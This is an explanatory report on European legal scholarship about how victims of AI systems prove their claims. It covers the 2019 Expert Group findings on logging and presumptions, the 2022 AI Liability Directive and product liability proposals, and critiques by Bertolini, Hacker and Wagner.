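# European legal scholars on proof and disclosure in AI liability cases

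## Why victims struggle to prove their case, and what the 2019 Expert Group proposed

A person injured by an AI system can seek compensation from the company that developed it or the one that operated it. The claim usually rests on tort law, which sets out when someone must pay for harming a person with whom they have no contract. Tort law in the European Union is mostly national. The main exception is product liability, which the EU harmonised in 1985 with the Product Liability Directive. European legal scholars have debated for several years how injured people can prove facts that only the developer or operator can see, and what courts should do when that proof is unavailable.

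What a claimant must prove depends on the kind of liability. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove the damage, the defendant's breach of a duty of care, and the causal link between them. Under product liability, the claimant must prove a defect instead of a breach. A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. Lawyers class product liability as strict liability because it requires no proof of a breach of duty, but the need to prove a defect makes it less strict than it sounds. Many national traffic laws are stricter, requiring a victim to show only that the car was in operation when the accident happened.

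Some losses fall outside these rules however good the evidence is. Every European country compensates injury and damage to physical property, but several are much more reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Someone who loses savings to a faulty trading algorithm may therefore have no tort claim.

The claimant normally bears the burden of proof and loses if the court remains unconvinced. How convinced a judge must be varies from country to country, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a panel convened by the European Commission. Most civil law systems, the tradition of continental Europe, require near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability. Common law countries such as Ireland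 require only a probability above 50%. If the evidence made it 70% likely that a faulty software update caused a crash, an Irish court would award full compensation if the other conditions were met, while a court applying the stricter standard could award nothing.

### Opacity and secrecy

AI makes proof harder in two ways that are easily confused. Technical opacity means that nobody can readily explain why the system produced a given output. There is also institutional secrecy, where the firm has records that would help but refuses to disclose them.

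The Expert Group illustrated opacity with a smoke detector that fails to sound. If the wiring is bad, an inspector may be able to see the fault. If the firmware is bad, someone has to analyse the code and check how it works with the hardware. A system that has kept learning from outside data since its release is even harder to examine, because the original design may no longer be enough to explain the criteria behind its decisions. Updates may also come from a company other than the original producer, so the claimant has to find out which version went wrong before knowing whom to sue. The claimant needs experts for all this, and has to pay them before knowing whether the case has merit.

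Opacity also makes fault harder to define. Courts have a developed idea of how a careful human driver or surgeon behaves, but there may be no settled model of how a new kind of AI system should function. In that case, the claimant has to establish the standard of care as well as prove that the defendant fell below it.

Secrecy is a more ordinary problem and long predates AI. Hospitals keep the patient's file, and manufacturers keep the test reports. With AI, the relevant material includes design documents, training data and logs (automatic records of what a system did and when). This report uses "evidence asymmetry" to mean that the defendant holds the documents, data and logs that the injured person needs to prove the claim.

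Secrecy and opacity call for different remedies. A court can address secrecy with a disclosure order, which makes a party hand over evidence it holds. This helps much less with opacity, since a claimant who receives a million lines of log data still needs an engineer to interpret them. A rebuttable presumption, a fact the court treats as true until the other side proves otherwise, can help with both. But when a system is opaque even to its developer, a presumption settles who bears the loss without revealing what happened. The experts noted that a defendant who has paid compensation and then tries to recover the money from a supplier may face the same opacity.

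In the United States, secrecy is less of an obstacle because of discovery. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, so a claimant can start with a reasonable suspicion and look for proof afterwards. Ireland, also a common law country, has its own form of discovery. In most continental European systems, the parties must allege specific facts and offer evidence for them, the judge directs the taking of evidence, and by tradition neither party has to give the other evidence to use against it. Courts can order a party to produce a document, but the claimant typically has to identify it and tie it to a fact already alleged. Judges tend to reject broader requests as fishing expeditions. Someone hurt by an AI system rarely knows which test reports or log files exist, and so cannot ask for them by name.

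European courts had ways of helping claimants prove their case long before AI liability became a concern. With prima facie evidence, a judge accepts that an outcome typically follows from a certain course of events, and the claimant need not prove every link in the chain. The defendant can defeat this by proving a genuine possibility that things happened differently. In medical cases, courts have often held missing records against the hospital that should have kept them. German law presumes that a grave treatment error caused the patient's decline if that kind of error could have caused it. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case on vaccine damage, the EU's Court of Justice let French courts presume causation from circumstantial evidence, but held that the Product Liability Directive did not permit a full reversal of the burden of proof. It was unclear how far judges would extend these rules in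 AI cases.

### Who wrote the report, and what the Commission asked for

The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018 with two formations. One dealt with the Product Liability Directive, and the other, the New Technologies Formation, wrote the 2019 report. Its sixteen members, most of them legal academics, included Bernhard Koch and Ernst Karner from Austria, Gerald Spindler from Germany, Piotr Machnikowski from Poland, and Christiane Wendehorst, whose own position on liability later became influential. They met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and worked through cases such as autonomous cars, smart homes, medical applications and drones.

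The Expert Group had to assess whether existing liability rules suited the new technologies and recommend changes where they did not. It could go beyond existing national and EU instruments, but had to keep to non-contractual liability and leave aside safety regulation and technical standards. The report's 34 numbered findings are recommendations that do not bind the Commission, and some are much more precise than others.

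The experts concluded that existing law gives victims at least basic protection. In Finding 25, they kept the general rule that the victim must prove what caused the harm. The rest of their work on proof consists of exceptions to this rule, the most original of which concerns logs.

### Logging by design

The experts observed that digital technology, though opaque, can record events in more detail than older machines could. They proposed requiring producers to use this ability, with consequences in court for those that failed to do so.

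Finding 20 deals with when a producer must build in a means of recording. The information has to be of a kind typically essential for establishing whether a risk of the technology materialised. Logging must also be appropriate and proportionate, which depends on:

- whether it is technically feasible, and what it costs
- whether there are other ways to get the same information
- the type and size of the risks
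- any harm that logging may do to the rights of others.

Finding 21 adds that logging must comply with data protection law and the rules on trade secrets.

For example, the experts think autonomous vehicles should keep logs but a talking doll with AI should not. Traffic accidents are frequent and serious, logging equipment adds little to the price of a car, and without the data it may be impossible to work out which of two cars failed to respond to the other's signal. The doll might slip brand names into its conversation, but a log that could prove this would have to record a child's conversations, and the intrusion outweighs the benefit. A stranger might also hack the doll, but that risk calls for better security instead of logs.

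Finding 22 applies when the log is missing or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it. The court then presumes that the condition of liability the information would have proved is fulfilled. In the experts' example, two autonomous cars collide while negotiating which should enter a lane first. The owner of one car refuses to release its data, so the court presumes that this car signalled the other to go ahead and then went first itself.

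The presumption covers only one condition of liability. It works even if nobody forces the defendant to hand over the records. An owner whose log is damning may as well withhold it, because the presumption leaves that owner no worse off on this point than the log would have. The claimant is then protected on the disputed point, but the court may never learn what happened.

It would be unfair for an operator to bear the loss if the machine they bought never had a log. Under Finding 23, the operator compensates the victim and then has a recourse claim to recover the money from the producer who left the logging out.

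### The other rules on proof

Four further findings shift some of the burden of proof to the defendant, but each applies only if the claimant or the circumstances meet a certain condition.

| Finding | Condition | What the defendant may then have to disprove |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The technology caused harm, and proving the required level of safety, or the failure to reach it, would be disproportionately difficult or costly | Defectiveness |
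| 24 | The defendant broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Causation, fault or defectiveness, or more than one of them |
| 26 | A balance of six factors favours the claimant | Causation, to a degree that depends on the case |
| 27 | The technology caused harm, and proving the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult or costly | Fault |

Suppose a hacker gets into a home network in a way typical of badly secured household devices, and the owner shows that a connected kettle fell short of a legal cybersecurity standard. Under finding 24, the kettle's producer must then prove that the hacker came in through something else. The finding covers only safety rules adopted by lawmakers, not technical standards that develop in practice. The experts considered adding the opposite rule, under which a company that had complied with the safety rules would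 have a presumption in its favour. They rejected it because the technology changes faster than rulemakers can follow, and they did not want companies to stop watching for new dangers once they had met the written requirements.

Finding 26, on causation, is looser. A court would consider how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm, and how likely it is that the cause was either the technology or something else within the same party's sphere. It would also consider any known defect, how far anyone can trace and understand the system's processes afterwards, whether the data are accessible and comprehensible, and the kind and degree of harm. The experts also discuss adding together the probabilities of separate causes. Suppose a court puts the chance that an operator missed an update at 35%, and the chance that the operator's employee overloaded the machine at 30%. Neither cause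 reaches 50% alone, but together they make it 65% likely that the harm came from the operator's side. That can be a reason to make the operator disprove both.

Under findings 15 and 27, by contrast, the claimant must already have proved that the technology caused the harm. This limits their usefulness, because causation is often the hardest thing to prove. Finding 29 eases the problem when several companies jointly supply parts of what is in effect one product, such as a smart alarm and the platform it runs on, and the victim knows that one of the parts failed but not which. Each company would then be liable for the whole loss, and the companies would have to divide it among themselves.

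The experts also proposed strict liability rules that would make some of these questions unnecessary. Findings 9 and 10 recommend strict liability for the operator of a technology that may typically cause significant harm, for example one used in non-private environments. The operator is the person who controls the technology's risk and who benefits from its operation. The operator may be a frontend operator, such as the owner who decides when a car drives, or a backend operator, such as the company that continuously updates its software. Finding 11 would make whichever has more control liable. The main candidates for strict liability were vehicles, drones and delivery robots. It would not normally cover smart home appliances, and might not cover stationary machines such as surgical robots. Findings 13 and 14 would extend the producer's strict liability to digital products, and to defects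 that appear after sale while the producer still controls the updates.

### A delivery robot without a log

Suppose a retailer's delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian on a pavement. She says it swerved into her, but the retailer says somebody pushed it, and the robot has no log to check.

The first question is whether the robot should have kept a log, and it probably should have. It moves among people and can injure them, recording its speed, steering and braking costs little, and the accident may be impossible to reconstruct otherwise. Continuous video of everyone on the pavement would be harder to justify, but this dispute does not need it. A steering record would have shown whether the robot turned under its own power, so under finding 22 the court presumes that it did. The retailer can still rebut this presumption, for instance with shop camera footage of teenagers jumping on the robot.

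She must still prove that she was injured and that this robot hit her. The presumption also doesn't cover facts that no reasonable log would have contained, such as whether the retailer had trained the employee who loaded the robot. The experts did not explain how a court should decide what a log that never existed would have recorded, and lawyers in a real case would surely argue about that.

If the retailer were strictly liable as an operator, she would not have to prove fault, and the missing log would matter only for causation. The logging rule matters more if she sues the producer and has to show a defect, or if the technology is one that the experts left outside strict liability.

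### Bertolini and Episcopo's critique

Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo, two private law scholars in Pisa, made the most thorough early criticism in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They accepted much of the diagnosis but objected that the experts had changed the basic rules of liability too little and tried to repair the results with rules of evidence.

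They had in mind cases such as logging, where a company that hands over its data avoids the presumption, but the claimant must still find the relevant portion and pay an engineer to interpret it. That may be worth the money for a serious injury but not for a small loss, so many small claims would never reach court and the companies would not pay for the harm. Bertolini and Episcopo made a similar point about safety rules. Smaller firms already find it expensive to have a product certified as compliant, and a private claimant trying to prove non-compliance would face similar costs. In their view, a proven breach of a mandatory safety rule should establish liability outright.

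The experts' text offers a partial answer. They wanted the data in readable format, which a bare data dump would hardly satisfy. Findings 15 and 27 also allow for a claimant who has the data but cannot afford to use them, since disproportionate cost is itself a ground for reversing the burden on defect or fault. This seems to me-

et the objection about cost, at least on paper. It does not make the outcome predictable. A judge decides what counts as disproportionate only after the claimant has sued, and Bertolini and Episcopo expected courts to apply so vague a test inconsistently. Relief on one element may also leave the claimant stuck on another, as when a court presumes the defect and the causal link remains unproven.

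Bertolini and Episcopo also objected to the number of liability rules and potential defendants. After a crash involving an autonomous car, the victim might have claims against the producer, a backend operator, the owner and the driver. Each extra defendant makes the case more expensive, and victims may end up suing the weakest one, typically the owner. The experts had tried to limit the number of defendants by placing operator liability on the person with more control, and they suggested that lawmakers name that person in advance, for example the provider who registers an autonomous vehicle. But the producer would remain liable alongside the operator, whereas Bertolini and Episcopo wanted a single entry point for all claims. To create one, they were even willing to consider a limited legal personality for certain machines, comparable to a company's. The experts had rejected legal personality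 in finding 8, reasoning that existing persons can bear the liability.

The objection hardest to answer from the 2019 report is that it deferred too much to national law. The experts declined to promote any specific measure on causation because they did not want to interfere with national rules of procedure. They also did not settle whether the EU or each member state should put their guidance into effect. Two courts could weigh the same six factors for the same robot and reach opposite results, and companies selling across Europe would face a fragmented market. The experts themselves remarked that harmonising only parts of liability law, as the Product Liability Directive did, does not always produce uniform results. Bertolini and Episcopo saw no reason why the EU could not legislate on evidence where it is closely tied to the substance of a claim. The Commission proposed such rules in 2022.

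They themselves preferred strict liability, with separate rules for each class of technology, imposed on one clearly identified party who controls the risk, profits from it and can insure against it. But lawmakers would have to define the classes and keep them up to date, and a victim whose case fit none of them would still face the ordinary rules of proof. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, later applied the idea to high-risk AI systems, which are subject to duties such as documentation, logging and human oversight under the EU AI Act. Bertolini argued that if a single operator were strictly liable for these systems, disclosure rules and rebuttable presumptions would become "largely redundant".

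## The 2022 proposals and Philipp Hacker's case for wider disclosure

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission published two proposals. The *AI Liability Directive* (AILD) dealt with evidence in fault-based claims involving AI, but the Commission later withdrew it. The other proposal was a replacement for the 1985 Product Liability Directive that would cover software, and lawmakers adopted an amended version in 2024.

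Both proposals combined disclosure orders with rebuttable presumptions. Neither reversed the burden of proof outright, because the Commission feared that a reversal would expose companies to more liability and slow the uptake of AI. The AILD left much to national law, including the definition of fault, the kinds of loss a victim can recover, and the standard of proof.

In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, called the 2022 proposals half-hearted. He would have preferred strict liability for some high-risk AI systems, but he also analyzed the evidence rules in detail and suggested fixes.

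### Ms Smith and the bank

Hacker tests the proposals on an invented case. A woman robs a bank, and the security cameras film her without a mask. The bank runs its face recognition software on the footage, and the system identifies one of the bank's customers, Ms Smith, as very likely the robber. The match automatically triggers a freeze on all her assets at the bank. She misses payments, loses her home and runs up penalties on her credit line. A few weeks later it turns out that the system identified the wrong person. Only 25% of the images in its training data showed women, and both the bank and the developer, SmartView Ltd, knew this.

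Ms Smith wants compensation from both companies. In the AI Act's terms, SmartView is the provider, which develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the bank is the user (a "deployer" in the adopted Act), which operates it. Hacker treats the software as a high-risk AI system.

She cannot see the training data, so she cannot show that it contained too few women. Even if she could, she would have to show that the imbalance caused her misidentification, and a system trained on equal numbers of men and women also makes mistakes.

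### Getting the evidence under the AILD

Article 3 of the Commission's proposal would let Ms Smith seek relevant evidence before suing anyone. She first has to ask SmartView for it. If SmartView refuses, she can ask a court for a disclosure order, though the refusal itself creates no presumption against SmartView. To get the order, she has to present facts and evidence that make a claim for damages plausible. Proof of the wrong match, the frozen account and the eviction should be enough.

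The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set that would prove a breach of the AI Act. For Ms Smith, that might mean a breakdown of the training images by sex and the system's test results for women, but not the source code. The court must also weigh SmartView's interest in protecting its trade secrets. If it orders SmartView to disclose a trade secret, it can limit who reads the documents and who attends the hearing.

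Once she has sued, she can also ask the court to order SmartView to preserve evidence. If she sues only the bank, the court can still order SmartView to disclose evidence, but only after she has made all proportionate attempts to get it from the bank.

Under Article 3(5), if a defendant ignores an order, the court presumes the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. If SmartView withholds the composition of its training data, the court presumes that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality rules, and SmartView has to prove otherwise. The presumption applies only to a defendant in a claim for damages. If a company defies an order before Ms Smith sues, or is not a party to the case, the court can use only its ordinary means of enforcement.

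### What Article 4 presumes

To win, Ms Smith has to connect SmartView's breach to the system's output, and the output to her losses. Article 4 presumes only the connection between the breach and the output, and only under three conditions:

- she has proved the breach, or the court has presumed it under Article 3(5), and the duty was directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred
- it is reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output
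- she has proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

Only certain breaches of the AI Act count against the provider of a high-risk system. They concern the quality of the training data, transparency, design for human oversight, accuracy and security, and failure to correct or recall a faulty system. Hacker thinks SmartView arguably broke the rule that training data must represent the people on whom the system will be used. It is also reasonably likely that a shortage of women in the data made errors about women more common. SmartView might still argue that the AI Act protects safety and fundamental rights, and that the Act's data rules are not directly intended to prevent late-payment penalties.

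The link between the output and the damage is easy to prove here because the freeze was automatic. If an employee had looked at the match and then decided to freeze the account, the AILD would not have covered the claim. Recital 15, part of the explanatory text before the directive's articles, excludes damage that follows from a human assessment when the AI system only supplied information or advice. Hacker wanted the presumption of breach to apply in those cases too.

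Ms Smith must also prove the damage, and national law decides whether she can recover it. In a country that rarely compensates pure economic loss, she could receive nothing from SmartView even if she won every argument about evidence.

Under a further exception for high-risk systems, the court cannot apply the presumption if the defendant shows that the claimant has reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to disclose evidence and keep good records. Hacker worried that "reasonable access" might include access to an expert whom the claimant would have to pay, although he thought the recitals suggested otherwise. For systems outside the high-risk category, Article 3 does not provide for disclosure, and the Article 4 presumption applies only if the court considers the causal link excessively difficult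 to prove.

### The product liability route

Under the product liability proposal, Ms Smith could sue SmartView as the manufacturer of defective software, but not the bank, which only uses it. Article 8 of the Commission's text resembles the AILD's disclosure rule, with the same plausibility test and similar protection for trade secrets. It covers products of every risk level and does not require her to ask SmartView for the evidence first, but she can use it only after bringing a claim.

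Article 9 then gives her three ways to have the court presume that the software was defective:

- SmartView fails to disclose the evidence as ordered
- she shows that the software breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of damage
- she shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

Hacker suggests the last of these as a way to save time and money. He considers a wrong match as obvious a malfunction as a glass bottle exploding in normal use, which is the Commission's own example. The comparison is open to doubt, because every face recognition system misidentifies some people, whereas nobody expects a sound bottle to explode. Elsewhere in the article, Hacker argues that courts should look for defects in an AI system's overall performance instead of in a single error. On that view, one wrong match is weak evidence of a defect until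 someone has measured how often the system misidentifies women.

Anyone can check whether a system has confused two people, but a bad credit score is harder to prove because there is no "true" score to compare it with. Hacker therefore expects that claimants in scoring cases will need the data, the model and an expert.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with such a defect. Hacker wanted the text to make clear that a presumed defect is enough, so that a claimant could combine the two presumptions. Article 9(4) adds a fallback for cases of great technical or scientific complexity. If Ms Smith faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, she need only show that the product contributed to the damage and that the disputed defect or link is likely. She must argue that the difficulties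 exist, but she doesn't have to prove them or explain how the system works.

| | AILD proposal | Product liability proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach or defect | She proves a breach, unless SmartView disobeys an order to disclose or preserve evidence | She proves a defect, unless one of the presumptions in Article 9 applies |
| Causal link | The court may presume that the breach led to the output; she proves that the output led to the damage | The court may presume that the defect led to the damage |
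| Damage | She proves it, and national law decides what she can recover | She proves it, and it must result from injury, property damage or lost data |

Hacker concludes that these rules give Ms Smith several promising routes to compensation from SmartView, but the claim as he describes it would fail. Her eviction costs and penalties are pure economic loss, which the product liability proposal does not cover (see the last row of the table). She would need some other harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury, to bring a claim. Later in the article, Hacker notes the same problem with credit scoring, recruitment and insurance pricing, which typically cause direct financial loss. He wanted product liability to cover pure economic loss at least for high-risk systems.

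### Where disclosure falls short

Hacker welcomes the disclosure rules but thinks many claimants would struggle to use them. He compares the plausibility test with EU anti-discrimination law, where a claimant can shift the burden of proof by presenting facts that suggest discrimination, but many victims cannot gather even those facts. He would ask AI claimants only for evidence that they suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. A competitor of the defendant would still have to show a plausible claim, since it might be suing to obtain trade secrets. The lower threshold would probably let in more weak claims, and judges would have to rely more on proportionality to limit requests.

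Both proposals covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never made the records required by the AI Act could truthfully answer that it had nothing to disclose. Hacker would extend disclosure to evidence that the defendant is legally required to have, even if the defendant must create it for the case. The Commission's product liability proposal partly addressed this problem by allowing courts to demand new documents compiled from existing evidence and by treating the lack of a legally required logging function as a safety breach.

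The amendment would work better for some kinds of evidence than others. If SmartView has kept the model, it can still measure the error rate for women, but it cannot recreate a missing log of what the system did on the day of the robbery. If the log is missing, the amendment would presumably help because a defendant that fails to comply is presumed to be in breach, much as the Expert Group's rule on missing logs would have helped.

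Claimants may be unable to understand the evidence they receive, because providers write AI Act documentation for engineers and regulators rather than for lawyers and judges. Hacker therefore wanted evidence disclosed, as far as possible, in a form that an average claimant's lawyer can understand. This would make it easier to decide whether to sue, though a careful lawyer would still want an expert to check the other side's account.

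Experts are expensive, a complaint Bertolini and Episcopo had made about the Expert Group's approach. Hacker added that because defendants avoid the presumption by disclosing evidence, they have a reason to overwhelm claimants with inconclusive data. He proposed better access to litigation funding for claimants who cannot pay. He also wanted safety breaches and obvious malfunctions, both triggers in the product liability proposal, to trigger the AILD's presumption of breach. A claimant harmed by an obvious malfunction might then spend less on experts.

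For Hacker, the biggest problem with the AILD's disclosure rule was that it covered only high-risk systems. The Commission had not wanted to make providers of less risky systems keep records that the AI Act did not require. Hacker replied that the product liability proposal already exposed those providers to disclosure. He also thought the AI Act measured the wrong kind of risk for this purpose. An application that seriously harms five people in a society of a million may not be high-risk for society, but those five people still need a remedy.

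In the Commission's and Council's versions of the AI Act, the main duties did not apply to autonomous vehicles, and the high-risk list left out emotion recognition and most insurance pricing. The European Parliament's version added emotion recognition to the list in June 2023. Hacker wanted lawmakers to add all three to the high-risk category or, failing that, to extend the AILD's rules to them. Either change would still leave other unlisted systems uncovered, but his separate proposal to make the two disclosure regimes identical would cover them if lawmakers chose the wider scope.

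The AILD proposal let claimants request evidence before suing. Under the product liability proposal, they had to sue first, which in many countries means paying court fees and a deposit. Hacker proposed adding pre-trial disclosure to the product liability rules, in the same court that would hear the main claim, so that victims would not need to hire lawyers near the defendant's headquarters. He also wanted courts to be able to order that evidence be preserved, and to presume the product defective if the defendant disobeyed. Pre-trial disclosure can spare companies some lawsuits, since a claimant who finds nothing may give up. But it can also be used to extract trade secrets or pressure a small company, so Hacker suggested drawing on American courts' experience with protective orders, which restrict what a party must reveal and to whom.

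### Oversight that comes too late

Hacker's sharpest criticism concerns Ms Smith's claim against the bank. The AI Act requires the user of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions. If SmartView's instructions called for a person to check each match, the bank broke this duty, because nobody checked any of them.

Article 4 would then presume that the bank's breach led to the system's output. But a human reviewer sees the match only after the system has produced it, so the software would have named Ms Smith with or without a reviewer. The bank can therefore easily rebut the presumption, which may not even arise, because a later failure to check is not reasonably likely to have influenced an earlier output. Ms Smith instead needs the court to presume that a reviewer would have caught the error before the bank froze her account.

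In Recital 15, the Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove than usual when a human decision comes between the AI system and the damage. Hacker disagreed because, without settled standards for proper oversight, Ms Smith would have trouble proving what a competent reviewer would have noticed. He proposed a presumption of causation for breaches that occur after the output. The presumption would also cover providers that had designed their systems without effective means of oversight or had failed to supply explanations that could have exposed the error in time.

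He considered a possible defence of the Commission's wording, that earlier oversight might have revealed the system's poor performance on women and led SmartView to change the model before the robbery. He found this far-fetched as a reading of Article 4. But the AILD also listed a user's failure to suspend or interrupt the system where appropriate, and suspension prevents later outputs. Since the bank knew about the skewed training data, Ms Smith could argue that it should have stopped using the software before the robbery. This might bring her within Article 4, although she would have to prove that the bank had a duty to stop.

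### When every model makes mistakes

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system trained on balanced data would misidentify 1% of women, while SmartView's skewed system misidentifies 4%. Out of 1,000 women, the balanced system would get 10 wrong and SmartView's gets 40 wrong. The breach accounts for the difference:

(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

Three in four errors would not have happened without the breach. If nothing else distinguishes Ms Smith from the other misidentified women, there is a 75% chance that the breach caused her misidentification. This assumes that the 10 women the balanced system would have misidentified are all among the 40 that SmartView misidentified. If some were not, the breach would account for more of SmartView's errors.

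Under a "more likely than not" standard, a 75% probability is enough for Ms Smith to prove this causal link without a presumption. But she would need both systems' error rates, and an expert may have to build the balanced system to measure its rate. Under a standard close to certainty, she fails even with perfect statistics, because there is a one in four chance that a balanced system would have made the same mistake.

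Article 4 could help Ms Smith under the stricter standard. A 75% chance should satisfy the "reasonably likely" condition, so the court would presume the causal link and SmartView would have to rebut it. SmartView would naturally reply that every model errs and that even an excellent one might have produced the same match. If a genuine possibility of another cause is enough, as with prima facie evidence, SmartView succeeds. If SmartView must prove that its breach did not cause the match, a 25% chance of another cause is far too low. The AILD left the standard of proof to national law, and its recitals suggested only that a defendant could show that its fault could not have caused the damage.

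Hacker wanted a recital in both proposals stating that the general fallibility of machine learning is not enough to rebut the presumption of causation. Otherwise, he argued, the presumption would be useless in every machine learning case. SmartView could presumably still offer evidence about this particular match, for example by training a balanced version of the system and showing that it also picks Ms Smith from the footage.

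The amendment is harder to apply when the statistics favour the defendant. If the balanced system's error rate were 3% instead of 1%, the breach would account for only one error in four. A court might still think it reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, and SmartView could have to pay for a mistake that it would probably have made anyway. Under Hacker's wording, SmartView could not rebut the presumption just by arguing that models make mistakes, but it is unclear whether it could do so with those figures.

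## Wagner, Wendehorst and others: are evidence rules the right remedy?

Hacker wanted wider disclosure and stronger presumptions. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, doubted in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) that the AILD was needed at all. He fully supported the product liability proposal and thought it left very little for a second directive to cover.

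### Wagner's case against a second directive

Wagner starts with who controls the car. The driver of an ordinary car chooses its speed and direction. In a fully autonomous car the driver becomes a passenger, and Wagner sees no more reason to make that person pay for a crash than to make bus passengers pay when the bus hits something. The manufacturer programmed the car's behaviour and can usually keep changing it through updates.

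His next premise is that liability should fall on whoever can make the system safer, because the prospect of paying damages gives that party a reason to do it. An owner who has no influence over how the car drives can reduce the risk only by using it less. In Wagner's view, even encouraging owners to do that does not require making them liable, because a manufacturer that pays for accidents can charge heavy users more, much as motor insurers already do.

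Product liability targets the manufacturer, and the 2022 proposal to revise it already included disclosure orders and presumptions of defect and causation. The AILD offered similar help against the provider, which is essentially the same company. Wagner thought it made little difference that one proposal presumed a defect and the other a breach of duty. The most important defects lie in a product's design or instructions, and such a defect itself indicates that the manufacturer was careless. He concluded that the AILD would play no role in claims against manufacturers for injury or for damage to private property.

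The AILD also covered users, whom the product liability proposal mostly did not cover. But the AI Act required little of users beyond following the instructions, monitoring the system and feeding it relevant data, and a claimant cannot use a presumption of causation against a user who has breached no duty. A user who substantially modified a system would already count as a manufacturer under the product liability proposal.

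That leaves harm that product liability does not cover. Suppose an autonomous car crashes and damages a private car and a delivery van used only for business. The private car's owner can use the product liability proposal's evidence rules against the manufacturer. The van's owner has to rely on national tort law, which Wagner says lacks such rules. The AILD would have supplied them, but only if the AI system was the suspected cause. If the brakes failed for an ordinary mechanical reason, the AILD would not have helped the van's owner, although the private car's owner could still use the product liability rules.

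Wagner would have closed this gap by extending product liability to all property, whatever its use. The AILD might also have helped the van's owner less than Wagner assumed. Its disclosure rule applied only to high-risk AI systems, and the main duties for such systems in the Commission's draft of the AI Act did not apply to motor vehicles.

Two other gaps concern personality rights and discrimination. Software that insults members of a group might infringe personality rights, which protect a person's honour, dignity and privacy. Discrimination is harder to cover, because it infringes the general right of personality only if it also demeans the victim and someone learns of it. Wagner thought the AI Act might lead courts to take a broader view.

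The other gap is pure economic loss. In Germany, breaking a law that protects the injured person's interests can be a tort in itself, and Wagner argued that the AI Act is such a law. Because the draft Act repeatedly mentions banks, he thought it might support a claim by someone refused credit by a bank's system. He was wary of going much further, quoting the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning about liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", and he rejected Hacker's idea of bringing pure economic loss into product liability.

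Wagner judged the AILD's benefits to be "certainly not nothing, but also not much", but that depends on who is suing. Of the two proposals, only the AILD could have helped Ms Smith, whose losses were purely financial. Civil society groups raised a related concern when the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AILD. In the *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), they accepted that the proposal needed improvement but said its withdrawal would leave legal gaps, and asked for new rules.

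### The fear of American discovery

Wagner did not object to disclosure itself. He thought it especially important for digital products, because an injured person cannot examine the program involved in the accident. The EU had used a similar rule in intellectual property cases since 2004.

Wagner gave three reasons why disclosure would not bring American discovery to Europe. A claimant has to show that the claim is plausible before the court orders disclosure. In most of Europe the loser pays the winner's legal costs, so suing merely to extract a settlement is risky. And a court can protect confidential material by restricting access to the judges and to lawyers or experts bound to secrecy. Wagner acknowledged the drawback that the opposing party never sees the evidence.

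Wagner cites a 2022 article by Gerald Spindler, who had served on the Expert Group, as the opposing view on whether the disclosure rules would import US-style discovery.

The argument about costs is stronger for the product liability proposal, where the claimant has to sue first, than for the AILD, which also allowed requests before a lawsuit. In *AI Liability*, Kullas and Harta (2024) of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank in Freiburg, warned that an early request carries less financial risk than a lawsuit, so a company might use one to find out about a competitor's product. Like Hacker, they saw advantages in early disclosure, but they wanted each member state to decide whether to allow it.

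Much then depends on how courts interpret "plausible", which neither proposal defined. Kullas and Harta found a possible guide in German competition law. In 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a person seeking evidence for a damages claim needs concrete indications that make the claim probable to some degree, though it need not be overwhelmingly probable. If courts read the AI rules the same way, a request based on mere suspicion would fail, but someone with a broken leg and a witness who saw the robot swerve would probably succeed.

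### Two provisions Wagner would have changed

Article 4(2) of the AILD listed the breaches of the AI Act that could trigger the presumption of causation against providers of high-risk systems. Wagner objected that the list was closed. The word "only" excluded any further duties that national courts might develop for these providers, while the equivalent list for users seemed to be open. The list also omitted the duty to run a risk management system, so a provider that used good training data but never considered what could go wrong might break the AI Act without triggering the presumption. Wagner conceded that one duty that was on the list, to make systems accurate, robust and secure, seemed broad enough to capture tort law's standard of care.

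In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, points to a further problem with Article 4. Article 4(2) required the claimant to prove the breach, but under Article 3(5) the court presumed a breach because the defendant had withheld the proof. Wagner thought the two presumptions would work in sequence, so that a refusal to disclose would lead first to a presumed breach and then to a presumed causal link. A court that took the wording of Article 4(2) literally might presume the breach but not the causal link.

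Wagner would have deleted Article 9(4) of the product liability proposal, the fallback for technically or scientifically complex cases. It requires the claimant to show that the product "contributed" to the damage. Wagner could not see what this meant other than "caused", in which case the claimant has already proved causation and the court has nothing left to presume. The provision made sense to him only as a lower standard of proof, under which the claimant would have to show that a defect or causal link was more likely than not. He also doubted that the provision was needed, because he saw no reason for a court to presume a defect if the product had not malfunctioned or broken any safety rule and the manufacturer had disclosed everything.

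One answer to the point about causation is that a delivery robot that knocks someone over has contributed to the injury whether or not it was defective, so the court still has to decide whether a defect was the reason. Article 9(4) would let the court presume that link. The provision would also help claimants in countries where judges require near certainty.

### Wendehorst on the harms that product liability misses

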